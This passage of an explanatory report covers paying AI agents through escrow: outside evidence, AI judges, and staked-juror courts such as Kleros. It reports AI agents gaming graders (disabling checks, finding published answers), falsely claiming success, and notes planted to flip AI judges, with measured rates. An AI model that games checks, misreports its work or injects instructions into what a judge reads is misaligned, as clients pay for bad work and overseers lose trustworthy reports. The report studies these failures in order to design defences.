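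In the objective workflow that needed only an authorisation, a sound check of the list existed, but payment did not depend on it. The researchers call this a "break" and call missing evidence a "hole". Requiring a receipt fixed the break within one system. The break returned when payment happened in a second system, because the link between the two systems confirmed that funds had arrived but not that anyone had accepted the work. Making payment depend on a valid receipt stopped nine improper payments in each objective workflow that used two systems.

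The repairs did less for honest providers. With all of them in place, providers who did good work still weren't paid by the deadline in five of 11 objective cases and seven of 11 subjective ones. In the five objective cases, the evaluator had issued a defective approval, for example one for the wrong task. The payment contract correctly refused it, but the provider could not request a new check because that was allowed only after the evaluator rejected the work or failed to respond.

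The researchers then tested all 364 lists of up to five entries made from −1, 0 and 1, running each in 32 combinations of workflow, repair and condition, for a total of 11,648 cases. Every list produced the same pattern of outcomes, so the failures came from the connections between components, not from the sorting. The check is exhaustive only for these short lists and does not cover tasks that need judgement.

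The same gap appeared in the real ERC-8183 escrow. Eight AI models each computed hashes for eight document tasks, and all 64 results were correct. The researchers then replaced the input evidence in one test and the submitted answer in another. When the contract paid on the evaluator's approval alone, it paid for all 64 altered jobs in each test. When it recomputed the hash before paying, it rejected them all. In a similar set of tests, recomputing the hash used about 3 to 21 times as much gas (Ethereum's unit for charging for computation) as an ordinary acceptance.

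### Paying only on outside evidence

A provider has more reason to influence the verdict when the verdict determines the provider's pay. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes a rule called settlement factorization, under which the client may use a provider's report to make decisions, but the report may not contribute to the evaluation that sets the provider's pay.

Suppose a client wants to move a software system and several providers submit plans. The client first turns each plan into a standard record of claims and sources, so that persuasive wording does not count as evidence. Every plan can then influence whom the client hires, but once the work is finished, the winner's pay depends on evidence it did not write, such as hidden tests, later audits or reports from others. For the grocery job, the judge would compare the provider's table with prices from elsewhere and ignore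 the provider's account of how carefully it worked.

Some influence may still leak through, for instance if the judge sees a summary the provider wrote. Della Penna compares the actual evaluation with a reference version that excludes the provider's report. The leak, ε, is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any result. If *L* is the most pay that can depend on the result, the leak reduces the financial advantage of honesty by at most 2*L*ε. The factor is two because an honest provider may lose up to *L*ε and a dishonest one may gain up to *L*ε. Della Penna constructs a case that reaches this limit, so no smaller bound holds in general.

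The theorem is about honest reporting, but the same arithmetic applies to effort. With the Qwen3.5 9B judge, honest work on the $1,000 job was most profitable as long as it cost less than $340. If the provider's text could shift the verdict by 10 percentage points, that limit could fall by $200 (2 × $1,000 × 0.1) to $140. A 17-point shift would reduce it almost to zero.

Raising the payment does not fix a large leak, because it also raises the reward for manipulation. It does help when the provider is tempted by something other than the payment, such as a side benefit from steering the client's decision. Random audits reduce the leak itself. If the client uses the reference evaluation for half of the jobs, and the provider cannot predict which, ε halves and the limit in the example rises from $140 to $240.

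The bound keeps honesty profitable only if the outside evidence had already made it profitable by a wide enough margin. It does not make that evidence correct, or stop collusion or one owner posing as several providers. The size of the leak, ε, is also hard to establish. Testing can show a minimum, but a guaranteed maximum has to come from the system's design, for example by adding controlled random noise to the evaluation. Della Penna suggests experiments to measure leaks but reports none.

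### What each kind of evidence can cover

The most useful outside evidence depends on the task.

| Evidence | Tasks it suits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Code, data and other work with checkable answers | Faults outside the tests, and matters of taste |
| Execution logs | Actions in a known system, such as a booking or an upload | Whether the agent understood what it read |
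| Hardware attestation | Running an agreed program on the provider's machine | Whether the program's inputs were true |
| Cryptographic proofs | Exact computations on fixed inputs, such as sorting | Whether the inputs were true, and any work without an exact test |

Hidden tests suit the grocery table well. After the provider records the table's hash, so that it can't change the prices unnoticed, the evaluator looks up 30 prices chosen at random. If the provider invented 10% of the prices, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If collecting all 10,000 prices costs $400, checking 30 at the same rate costs $1.20. The check is much less likely to catch small frauds. If 1% of the prices were invented, it would miss them 74% of the time.

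Logs are most useful when the agent has to do something. ServiceNow's *Evaluation* says that in WebArena-Verified, a set of test tasks for web agents, navigating a site or changing something typically requires a check of network records, while only retrieving information may not. Inspect Evals' *ContractBench* describes a test that scores 33 tasks from web request logs and hash checks, without an AI judge. But a provider working on its own machine could fabricate its logs, so a client needs logs from the shops or an independent intermediary.

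Hardware attestation is another way to check what happened on the provider's machine. A protected part of the processor runs the agreed program and signs a statement identifying the program and its output. The client has to trust the chip. Sun and colleagues also note that repairs after a security flaw may delay or block an honest provider's receipt.

A secure chip will also certify the result of a false input. In April 2026, a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded sudden evening rises in temperature on two days when new Polymarket accounts won bets on the city's weather. DL News reported that France's weather agency filed a complaint about tampering, and Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that police opened an investigation. If someone did heat the sensor, attestation would still have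 produced a valid signature for the wrong temperature.

Cryptographic proofs do not depend on trusted hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone confirm that an output follows from a fixed input under a stated rule, without seeing private data. Sun and colleagues rated five general techniques, and only this one had full support for soundness. They rated its completeness as restricted because producing the proof may take too long or cost too much for the job. A proof could show that the provider correctly averaged the yoghurt prices in the table, but not that the shops charged those prices. It could also show that a particular AI judge read and accepted the table, but not that the judge was right.

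## How the text under review can sway an AI judge

An AI judge with the right table and reliable sources may still accept invented prices because of something the provider wrote.

### What an AI judge reads

For the grocery job, the judge receives the client's task description, a rubric (the criteria for accepting the work) and the table. Some operators add a log of the provider's actions or the provider's account of how it collected the prices. The provider therefore writes much of what the judge reads, and earns $1,000 if the judge approves.

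A language model reads all of this as one sequence of text. Markers show where the operator's instructions end and the table begins, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority. This makes a model likely to treat the table only as material to assess, but does not guarantee it. The model has to interpret the words in a cell to judge them, so it lacks the barrier that lets a conventional program store a spreadsheet cell without ever running its contents as a command.

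Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model processes for someone else, in the hope that the model will follow them. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model breaks rules its developer trained it to follow. Injection is the bigger concern here because injected text comes from an outsider, such as a provider whose file goes to the client's judge, while a jailbreaker is usually the model's own user.

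A judge can also be misled without following a planted instruction. It may accept the provider's unsupported claim to have visited all 50 shops, or prefer a polished table to a plain one with more accurate prices. Filtering every instruction out of the file would still leave the unsupported claim and the polished formatting.

### Instructions planted in the work

The strongest recent models resist simple prompt injections well. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, gave AI judges pairs of answers, inserted a note addressed to the judge into the worse answer, and counted how many correct verdicts the note reversed.

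| AI judge | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% |
| 14 low-cost decision models | 0.0% to 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, a small general model | 77.3% |

Decision models are cheap to run because they answer fixed questions with probabilities and write no text. Five of the 14 tested were about as resistant to the note as the large models, but it reversed at least 16.7% of the other nine models' correct verdicts. Accuracy did not reliably predict resistance. Mercury-Decide, the easiest of the 14 to mislead, had the third-highest average accuracy.

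Saving money on the judge makes little sense for a $1,000 job. In one of Subramanian's tests, Opus 5.5 scored 16 answers for about 13 cents. Reading a large table would cost more, but still very little compared with the payment. For jobs worth a few cents, an operator has more reason to choose a cheap model, but should first test how well it resists being swayed by the text under review.

These rates come from ready-made notes, and an attacker who tailored the text to one judge might do better. The wording of the operator's prompt also matters. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey mostly of older models, reports that changing only the prompt template can shift a judge's resistance by up to 40 percentage points.

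### Unsupported reports of success

Agents often report success when they have failed, even when nobody has told them to lie. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the misalignment episodes that researchers found in 20,574 coding sessions. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent predicted in all 54 rounds that its change would raise a conversion rate, but the rate stayed flat or fell in 56% of them.

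*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families. In airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in nearly half of the runs that failed. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the share was only 3%.

Advani then asked five AI judges to tell false successes from real ones. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, even with the agent's closing message removed. The judges gave higher completion scores to runs that contained confident claims, whether or not the task had succeeded. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting only the agents' reasoning in 800 web-task trajectories raised false acceptances by up to 90% in relative terms, and that warning the judge reduced the effect without removing it.

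By contrast, a randomised test on code found no detectable effect from adding the agent's own final message. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) showed three judges software patches from 21 agents, either alone, with the agent's own final message, or with its message about another bug. Adding the agent's own message changed how often the judges accepted incorrect patches by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points.

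The two results are compatible. Li's judges were newer and could read the patch itself, whereas a judge of a customer-service conversation depends more on what the agent said. A provider's account is probably most dangerous when the judge cannot check it, as with the grocery table, where a real price and an invented one look the same.

False claims can also spread from one model to another. In *Don't Read the Log* (2026), a judge accepted 25% of failed video clips when it saw a plain log of how an agent had made them. It accepted 69% when the log also contained a smaller model's verdict, which was often wrong. An operator should therefore disregard a provider's statement that another checker has approved the table, unless the operator can confirm both the check and its quality.

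### Style over substance

Strong judges are still much easier to sway with style than with planted instructions. In Subramanian's tests, fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every judge that writes text, including Opus 5.5. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone changed between 58% and 91% of them. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5, two of the judges tested, checked the tone rewrites and found that most kept the substance.

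These figures come from tests in which judges chose between two answers, so they may overstate the effect on a judge that accepts or rejects a single table. An angry tone may also be a fair reason to mark down a chat reply, though not a list of prices.

AI judges also favor longer, more elaborate answers. The judges that write text lost about 9 to 19 points of accuracy when the worse answer was the more elaborate one. Asking a narrower question reduced the loss. The decision model Jev lost 12.9 points when asked to choose the better answer, but only 0.1 when given a reference answer and asked whether the final answers matched. For the grocery job, the narrower question is whether each sampled price matches the one the evaluator found, rather than whether the table is good.

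An agent's habits can also cause false rejections. Li had GPT-6 Sol judge customer-service conversations whose true outcomes were recorded in a database. It rejected 350 successful conversations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In about 32% of its explanations, it cited a rule against using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn, which the database score didn't take into account. On the retail tasks, GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better than Claude, although GPT-4o had done 9 points worse. A rubric should therefore list the rules that affect payment, instead of having the judge decide whether the agent "followed the policy".

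### Agents that exploit the grader

An agent may pass the acceptance test without doing the job, even if its owner is honest. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman published the results of a search for such behaviour in past tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. An AI tool scanned the logs, and people confirmed each success that it flagged as cheating.

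The researchers distinguish solution contamination, where an agent finds information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring.

| Test | How agents cheated | Share of logs, at minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found published answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
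| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Caused the required effect without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

The highest rate came from a set of only 15 tasks. Several models found the same loopholes, so one badly written acceptance test can cause many wrong payments. Failed attempts were far more common than successes. According to CAISI, all 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a puzzle's answer at least once, and none succeeded.

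Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones do the same. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested tried to cheat on hacking tasks. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates count attempts, so they are not comparable with CAISI's success rates. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, so asking the provider's agent whether it cheated is a weak check.

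One likely cause is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high scores during training. NIST's *Background* explains that this can teach the model to exploit loopholes. An agent told only to get the grocery table accepted has a similar incentive.

### From verdict to payment

The escrow does not correct a judge's mistakes. Sun and colleagues took their 14 models' scores for the 120 answers described earlier and passed them unchanged through the ERC-8183 escrow as the verdicts of 14 single judges and two small panels. They did this twice, once accepting only outputs in the exact format requested and once allowing small deviations. All 3,840 settlements followed the verdict supplied.

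Lenient reading raised the number of payments from 952 to 1,019 and the number of rejections from 736 to 760. Of the 67 extra payments, 27 went to good answers and 40 to bad ones.

Only the program that read the judges' outputs had changed, so an operator should keep the program, model and prompt fixed and disclose all three. With lenient reading, some honest providers are paid who would otherwise get nothing, but more of a weak judge's approvals also take effect. Five of the locally run models approved more than half of the bad answers.

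### Repeated attempts

Even a judge that is rarely wrong becomes unsafe if a provider can keep trying. If the judge accepts 2% of bad submissions and its errors are independent, a provider that makes 20 bad submissions has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of getting at least one accepted.

A limit of three attempts would reduce this to about 6%. A fee for each submission could make blind retrying unprofitable. A bad table that costs nothing to make earns $20 on average per submission (2% of $1,000), so the fee would have to exceed $20. The escrow could return the fee when the judge accepts the work, so that honest providers pay only after a false rejection. The fee would then have to exceed $20.41, because bad tables that the judge accepts would also get the refund.

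Under ERC-8183, a provider gets only one verdict per job but can send invented tables to 20 clients and expect to earn $400. A per-job limit doesn't prevent this, and a per-provider limit is weak when a new identity costs almost nothing. A fee on every submission covers both providers who spread submissions across clients and those who create new identities.

The 33% figure holds only if the judge's errors are independent across submissions. If the judge would reject the same table every time, resubmitting it unchanged gains nothing. If the provider learns from each rejection, its chances may be better than 33%. Detailed feedback helps an honest provider fix a mislabelled column, but a dishonest provider can also use it to work out what to disguise.

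The risk also depends on what the 2% measures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the share of all jobs that end in a false acceptance from the share of bad work that the checker accepts. If one table in 20 is bad and the judge accepts 40% of the bad ones, only 2% of all jobs end in a wrong payment. But each bad table still has a 40% chance of acceptance, which rises to 64% over two attempts, and the fee needed to deter retries is $400.

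An AI judge could realistically accept 40% of failed attempts at difficult work. Li asked three judges whether patches from 35 coding agents had fixed real bugs, showing them only the bug report and the patch. The median share of failed patches accepted was 40% for GPT-6 Sol and about 66% for both Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Some of those patches may have been correct, because the tests that failed them can be wrong. Using another model's review to adjust for this lowered the average rates by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

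### Fixing the model and prompt in advance

Andrew Hall's proposal for prediction markets, in the January 2026 essay for a16z crypto mentioned earlier, is to record the judge's exact model version and prompt on the blockchain before anyone bets. Traders could inspect them, along with the sources the model may use, and stay out if they disliked the arrangement. When the time came to settle, the same model would run the same prompt and its output would decide who gets paid. (Hall also argues that a model cannot be bribed, but its operator can.)

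Hall mainly argues that the model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." He gives the example of Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, on which people traded more than $6 million. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, and traders disagreed about which version of the result should settle the contract. If they had known the judge tended to follow official results, they could have allowed for that in the price.

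Agent jobs would also benefit, because a provider could find out before starting whether the judge accepts loyalty-card prices, and the client could not change the rubric after seeing the table.

The same judge's error rate can vary with the agent whose work it reviews. In Li's study, GPT-6 Sol's acceptance rate ranged from 2% of one agent's failed patches to 69% of another's. On the same bugs, judges accepted failed patches from the more successful half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. This does not prove that an agent's skill caused the difference, but a client who locks in a judge for a year should not assume that its error rate will stay the same as providers improve.

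If the judge's model and prompt are public, a provider can also run them privately on one invented table after another and submit only a version that passes. With a 2% false acceptance rate and independent errors, this takes 50 tries on average. Limits and fees on submissions do not help, because the contract receives only one. The problem is worse for agent jobs than for Hall's prediction markets, because the provider writes the table being judged, while a trader usually cannot rewrite the news reports that the judge reads.

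The judge's output must also be reproducible, or nobody can confirm that the operator ran the agreed model. When Li later gave the same patches to the same three judges, between 88.5% and 92.4% of the verdicts matched, so a different result on a second run is weak evidence that the operator cheated. A model hosted by a company may also become unavailable. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts in Li's study after 7,653 of 8,750 cases. Under ERC-8183, an honest provider would go unpaid if such an outage lasted past the deadline.

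Running an openly available model with fixed settings would make verdicts easier to reproduce, but it would also let providers test submissions against the same model beforehand and predict the verdict more reliably. A compromise is to publish the model and the criteria but keep some test cases secret until the provider submits. The client can record a hash of those cases beforehand to prove that it did not change them later.

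Hall accepts that models make mistakes and recommends starting with low-stakes contracts. People would still choose the models and decide what to do about obvious errors.

### What the defences leave unsolved

The simplest defence is to keep untrusted text away from the judge. In *Don't Read the Log*, hiding the agent's log raised the share of jobs that ended with a good clip to 86%. The rest failed because the judge misjudged the clips themselves. Sun and colleagues describe a stricter version, a standard record like Della Penna's that leaves out persuasive wording. It is difficult to produce that record without losing details that matter.

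Splitting the verdict into a checklist of narrow questions made eight of the nine vulnerable decision models in Subramanian's study more resistant to planted notes. But it also raised the success rate of another type of injection from 5.1% to 21.7% against DReX-Max, otherwise one of the most resistant models. An operator therefore has to test each combination of model and prompt.

Checking claims against records addresses false reports more directly. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an agent that recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. Two other judges passed the run, but a verifier that inspected the machine's stored files found the error. Results across many cases are more mixed. In retail customer-service tasks, the final check in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) rejected 61% of bad outcomes but also 17% of correct ones. Records that the provider could have fabricated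 offer even less protection.

Deterministic tests, such as a program that counts rows, are immune to persuasion. But they check only what their writers thought of, which is how agents got past the graders in CAISI's logs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds that test benchmarks often inspect a system's internal state, while a real evaluator may lack that access. Tests can also be too strict. Li had a separate model review 175 patches that failed their tests but that most judges accepted. It disputed the test result for 41 of them, and in 18 of those cases flagged the tests as possibly requiring more than the bug report did.

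CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) recommends protecting the scoring files, stating the rules clearly and adding checks that the agent does not know about. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, which would be impossible for a task that consists of visiting online shops.

Hidden checks become less reliable when the provider can make repeated attempts. If the provider submits five tables with 10% invented prices, and the evaluator draws a new random sample of 30 each time, the chance that at least one table passes is about 19%, compared with about 4% for a single table. Reusing the same sample is worse if the evaluator reveals which prices failed, because the provider can correct only those.

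Finally, an operator can mix tables of known quality into the judge's work and count its mistakes. The operator needs both good and bad tables, as Mohammadi (2026) showed in *trajectory-judge* by inserting faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults in each of four types. These faults did not change the reply, so the judge would have flagged the correct runs just as often. When the same model had to check every step, it caught all the faults of these types and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

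It takes many control cases to establish that a judge's error rate is low. To show with 95% confidence that a judge accepts less than 2% of bad tables, an operator must test it on 149 bad controls and see it reject every one. Even then, the result applies only to work that resembles the controls. When Li used a judge's error rates on one version of a coding agent to correct the judge's scores for the next version, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

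## How staked jurors decide cases and hear appeals

A client who believes an AI judge has accepted a table of invented prices needs someone else to decide. ERC-8183 has no appeal process, but an escrow can name an outside court. A juror court is an arbitration protocol that draws jurors from people who have staked tokens and pays those who vote with the majority. Kleros was the most active juror court on Ethereum in 2023, according to *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023).

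### From stake to ruling

Suppose the grocery escrow names Kleros as its arbitrator. Under the rules in *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021), the contract specifies a court that specialises in this kind of work, the number of jurors and the possible rulings, such as refunding the client, giving the provider another week or paying the provider. Jurors can also refuse to arbitrate, for example if the contract is part of something illegal.

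Anyone can become a juror by staking PNK, the protocol's token, in a court. The chance of selection is proportional to the stake. In the founders' example, six people have staked 10,000 tokens between them. The protocol draws five token numbers at random, and each number gives the token's owner one vote. One person's tokens are drawn twice, so that person gets two votes. Creating fake accounts gains an attacker nothing, because ten accounts with 100 tokens each have the same combined chance as one account with 1,000.

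Jurors must be drawn at random. An attacker who could choose the random numbers could open a sham dispute, take most of the jury seats, put a victim in the last one and outvote them to take part of their stake. In 2021 Kleros took its random numbers from Ethereum's blocks. Miners could not predict these numbers, but they could discard a block with an unfavourable one if they gave up the block's reward.

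Both sides then submit evidence and arguments. The jurors read these along with the court's policies, which are much like a judge's instructions to a jury. For the grocery job, the client might submit the 30 prices that the evaluator checked, and the provider might submit saved copies of the shops' pages.

In courts with hidden votes, each juror first submits a hash of the vote combined with a random value. After voting closes, the juror reveals both, and the contract checks them against the hash. Without the random value, anyone could hash each possible ruling and see which one matched. A juror who never reveals a vote loses at least as much as one who votes for the losing side. Jurors can still tell each other how they voted and even prove it, so Lesaege and colleagues propose a separate court to punish those who do. Some low-stakes courts leave votes public to save jurors the second step.

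The ruling with the most votes wins, even if it has less than half, so similar options can split the vote. For example, if jurors can give the provider seven, eight or nine more days, those who favour an extension may divide their votes among the three and let a refund win. An escrow that uses Kleros should therefore offer rulings that differ clearly.

### How jurors earn and lose money

Each vote puts at risk a deposit equal to a fixed share of the court's minimum stake. Jurors who voted for the final ruling share their round's fees and the deposits the others lose. Suppose three jurors hear the grocery case, the fee is $30 per juror and each deposit is $60. (Kleros actually pays fees in ether and takes deposits in PNK.) If the final ruling is a refund, the payoffs are as follows.

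| First-round votes for a refund | Each juror who voted for it | Each juror who did not |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | gains $30 | – |
| 2 of 3 | gains $75 | loses $60 |
| 1 of 3, reversed on appeal | gains $210 | loses $60 |

In the second row, the two majority jurors share $90 in fees and the $60 the third juror lost. Without such penalties, jurors would have no financial reason to read the evidence. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) points out that a juror who gets the same fee for any vote does best by flipping a coin.

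The size of the deposit affects whether jurors gain by studying a case. Let *f* be the fee, *D* the deposit, *M* the number of jurors and *e* the cost of studying the case. A careful juror's vote matches the final ruling with probability *p*, and a lazy juror's with probability *t*. Lesaege and colleagues calculate that if the other jurors are careful, a careful juror expects to earn (*f* + *D*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*) − *D* − *e*, while a lazy juror expects to earn (*t*/*p*)(*f* + *D*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*) − *D*.

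If careful jurors match the ruling 90% of the time, they earn about $29.90 per case before the cost of their effort, while jurors who flip a coin lose about $10. But if the court sides with providers in 70% of cases, a juror who always votes for the provider without reading anything makes almost $10 per case. Only a deposit above about $105 would make this unprofitable. The larger deposit would barely change a careful juror's average pay, because lost deposits go to other jurors, but each honest mistake would cost more.

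### Why jurors are expected to be honest

The design relies on focal points, also called Schelling points after the game theorist Thomas Schelling. A focal point is the answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. For example, many people who had to meet a stranger in New York tomorrow, with no way to communicate, would pick noon at Grand Central Terminal. Ethereum's founder, Vitalik Buterin, applied the idea to reporting facts. Suppose people vote in secret on whether it rained in Paris this morning, and voters in the minority must pay those in the majority. Each voter should expect the others to report the truth, and so should report it too.

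In *Guessing Is Not Judging*, a post on the University of Oxford's law blog, Hochgürtel objects that such jurors are paid to predict a majority rather than to find the right answer. Most disputes reach a court because the answer is not obvious, so there may be no focal point. There can also be "phony focal points", where everyone votes for a mistaken view because they expect everyone else to hold it. (In this post, the strangers in New York meet at Times Square, so even the standard example has more than one obvious answer.) In the forum thread *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*, someone who had heard a conference talk on Kleros similarly argued that even a juror with an argument that would change the others' minds has an incentive to vote with them.

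The claim that most disputes lack an obvious answer is doubtful for agent jobs, because a provider that invented prices may contest a refund simply because it has $1,000 to gain. The objection about shared mistakes is harder to answer. Courts in more than 170 jurisdictions can enforce arbitral awards. Hochgürtel concludes that jurors' rulings are not arbitral awards, but this matters less when an escrow pays automatically.

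Kleros addresses this by making jurors anticipate an appeal as well. It redistributes deposits according to the final ruling, so a juror who joins a mistaken majority loses money if a larger panel reverses the decision. In the table's last row, the one juror who voted for a refund receives all the fees and both lost deposits, $210 in total. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect. It gives jurors a reason to predict what a large, well-informed panel would decide rather than how the other two jurors will vote.

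The answer works only if someone is likely to appeal and the later panel is likely to be right, so a widespread misconception can survive every round. Lesaege and colleagues also prove, for a planned version with ranked votes, that jurors who cannot affect the outcome should rank the options by each option's chance of winning. These jurors should therefore rank the true answer first only if they expect it to win. In 2020, *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* reported that no empirical study of Kleros' error rate existed, and that the idea that its focal point is the truth "remains conjecture". Bribers can also exploit the jurors' dependence on one another's votes.

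### The appeal ladder

A party that loses before a panel of *n* jurors can appeal to a panel of 2*n* + 1. The table starts with three jurors and uses the same $30 fee.

| Round | Jurors | Fees for the round | Total jurors | Total fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ruling | 3 | $90 | 3 | $90 |
| First appeal | 7 | $210 | 10 | $300 |
| Second appeal | 15 | $450 | 25 | $750 |
| Third appeal | 31 | $930 | 56 | $1,680 |
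| Fourth appeal | 63 | $1,890 | 119 | $3,570 |

By the third appeal, the jurors have cost more than the $1,000 job. Lesaege and colleagues expect most cases to end well before then. The later rounds exist mainly to deter attackers, who would have to corrupt a larger panel with each appeal.

Larger panels are also more likely to reflect the majority view of the juror pool. If the protocol draws jurors independently from a pool where 70% would reach the right ruling, the majority is right 78% of the time with three jurors, 87% with seven, and 95% with 15. If only 40% of the pool would reach the right ruling, the figure falls from 35% with three jurors to 21% with 15. Appeals to larger panels can therefore correct an unlucky draw, but they also make a mistake shared by most of the pool more likely to win.

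### Who pays for an appeal

In the simplest arrangement, the party that appeals pays the new jurors and does not get the money back, even if it wins, so appealing makes sense only for fairly valuable disputes. Alternatively, both sides pay a deposit, and the loser's deposit covers the jurors. If only one side pays, it wins without another vote. A provider that won the first round could therefore lose the case if it cannot raise the deposit for the second.

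To prevent this, Kleros lets outsiders pay for either side. Each side must put up the jurors' fees plus an extra stake, and the winning side's backers receive the losing side's extra stake. For example, if the seven jurors cost $210, the extra stake might be $210 for the side that won the last round and $420 for the side that lost it.

| Side | Total deposit | Gain if it wins | Chance of winning needed to break even |
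|---|---|---|---|
| Won the last round | $420 | $420 | 50% |
| Lost the last round | $630 | $210 | 75% |

These terms protect the winner of the first round, since anyone who thinks the ruling will probably survive can profit by defending it. But an outsider who sees a 60% chance of reversal would lose $126 on average by backing an appeal if both sides paid. A ruling that most observers consider wrong might therefore stand unless the losing party pays for the appeal.

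Lesaege and colleagues acknowledge that backers lose money as a group because they jointly pay the jurors, and that both sides attract funding only when people disagree strongly about who will win. They suggest collecting a little extra from both parties at the start of a dispute as insurance against later appeal fees.

### Moving to a broader court

Kleros arranges its courts as a tree, with the General Court at the top and more specialised courts below it. Everyone who stakes in a specialised court also stakes in the courts above it. Once a panel exceeds a size set for its court, the next appeal goes to the court one level up. If that size is 10 in the court that hears the grocery case, the 15-juror panel is the last one there, and the 31 jurors for the next appeal come from the court above.

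The broader court is harder to capture because more people have staked in it, but its jurors may know less about the subject. The General Court's policy gives the example of a translation from English to Korean that its jurors cannot read. Under the policy, jurors in such a case should look for signs of an attack on the lower court, such as bribery. If they find none and lack the skills to judge the case, they should uphold the earlier ruling. This protects specialist rulings, but an appeal may fail to correct an honest mistake by the specialists.

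Small courts are the weak point, and the blogger deepfivalue, in *The Kleros experiment has failed*, alleges that an insider captured one of them.

### Splitting the token as a last resort

No appeal within Kleros can defeat someone who controls more than half of the staked tokens in the General Court. In that case, Lesaege and colleagues propose a fork, which would split Kleros and its token into two versions. After the last appeal, all PNK holders would vote on the dispute and state how much support a breakaway version would need before they would join it. In the founders' example, one holder disagrees with the winning ruling but stays because the breakaway version would have only 39% of the tokens, below that holder's minimum.

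The threshold exists because a close vote may reflect honest disagreement about one case, not a wish to split the community. Holders who staked tokens but did not vote would lose them, which should keep turnout high.

A fork is meant to leave an attacker with tokens in a court that nobody trusts. This deters people who care about the value of their tokens, but not someone who stands to gain more from one ruling than the tokens are worth. A fork also would not give the client its $1,000 back, because the escrow would still follow the main version's ruling. Contracts already in force could switch to the breakaway version only if all their parties agreed, and the winner of a corrupt ruling has no reason to agree.

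*Accord* (2026), a paper on a similar court for the Solana blockchain, lists the fork among Kleros' features, but in 2021 Lesaege and colleagues described it as a proposal with no formal mechanism. Members could still copy the code and try to persuade others to use the copy.

### What Doges on Trial exposed

In 2018, Kleros tested its design with Doges on Trial, a public list of pictures of the "doge", a Shiba Inu dog from an internet meme. Anyone could submit a picture, and anyone could challenge it before a jury. The organisers offered a reward, eventually 50 ETH, to anyone who got a picture of a cat onto the list.

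By 23 October 2018, people had submitted 1,035 images and challenged 135 of them, according to Kleros' *Doges on Trial*. Juries voted 189 times, and 155 of the votes were unanimous. Each of the 135 disputes had one initial vote, so the other 54 votes were appeals. At most 40% of disputes were appealed, and fewer if some were appealed more than once. The high share of unanimous votes suggests that many disputes had an obvious answer, but pictures of dogs are easier to judge than most contracts, and a unanimous jury can still be wrong.

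The largest depositor typically held 32% of the stake. Under the rules of the draw, a depositor with that share would hold a majority of votes on about 24% of three-vote panels and 15% of seven-vote panels. The larger panels used on appeal therefore reduce the influence of a large minority holder, but they would increase the influence of anyone holding more than half the stake.

Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* calculates that a juror who always voted "not doge", the more common answer, would have lost about 49 more deposits than they won. A juror loses a deposit for each wrong vote but wins none for agreeing with a unanimous jury. The calculation leaves out the fees such a juror would have earned, so it does not prove that this strategy would have lost money overall.

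The jurors could see one another's votes on the blockchain before casting their own. If they had been copying, few would have voted for the losing side after the majority was settled. Kleros found 11 such votes, compared with about 13 expected by chance, so there was no clear sign of copying. Kleros later introduced hidden votes, but not in every court. In May 2026, a proposal to use them in a new court for curated lists passed, but Kleros reported that a transaction error kept it from taking effect.

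People also submitted portraits of the doges who once ruled Venice. A juror who knew the history might still vote "not doge" because the other jurors probably did not know it. Hochgürtel describes this problem. Better evidence helped, as one portrait with an explanatory caption did well, while another with a less certain caption got mixed results. The pilot had no formal way to submit evidence, but by 2021 Kleros had a separate evidence period and a standard format for filings.

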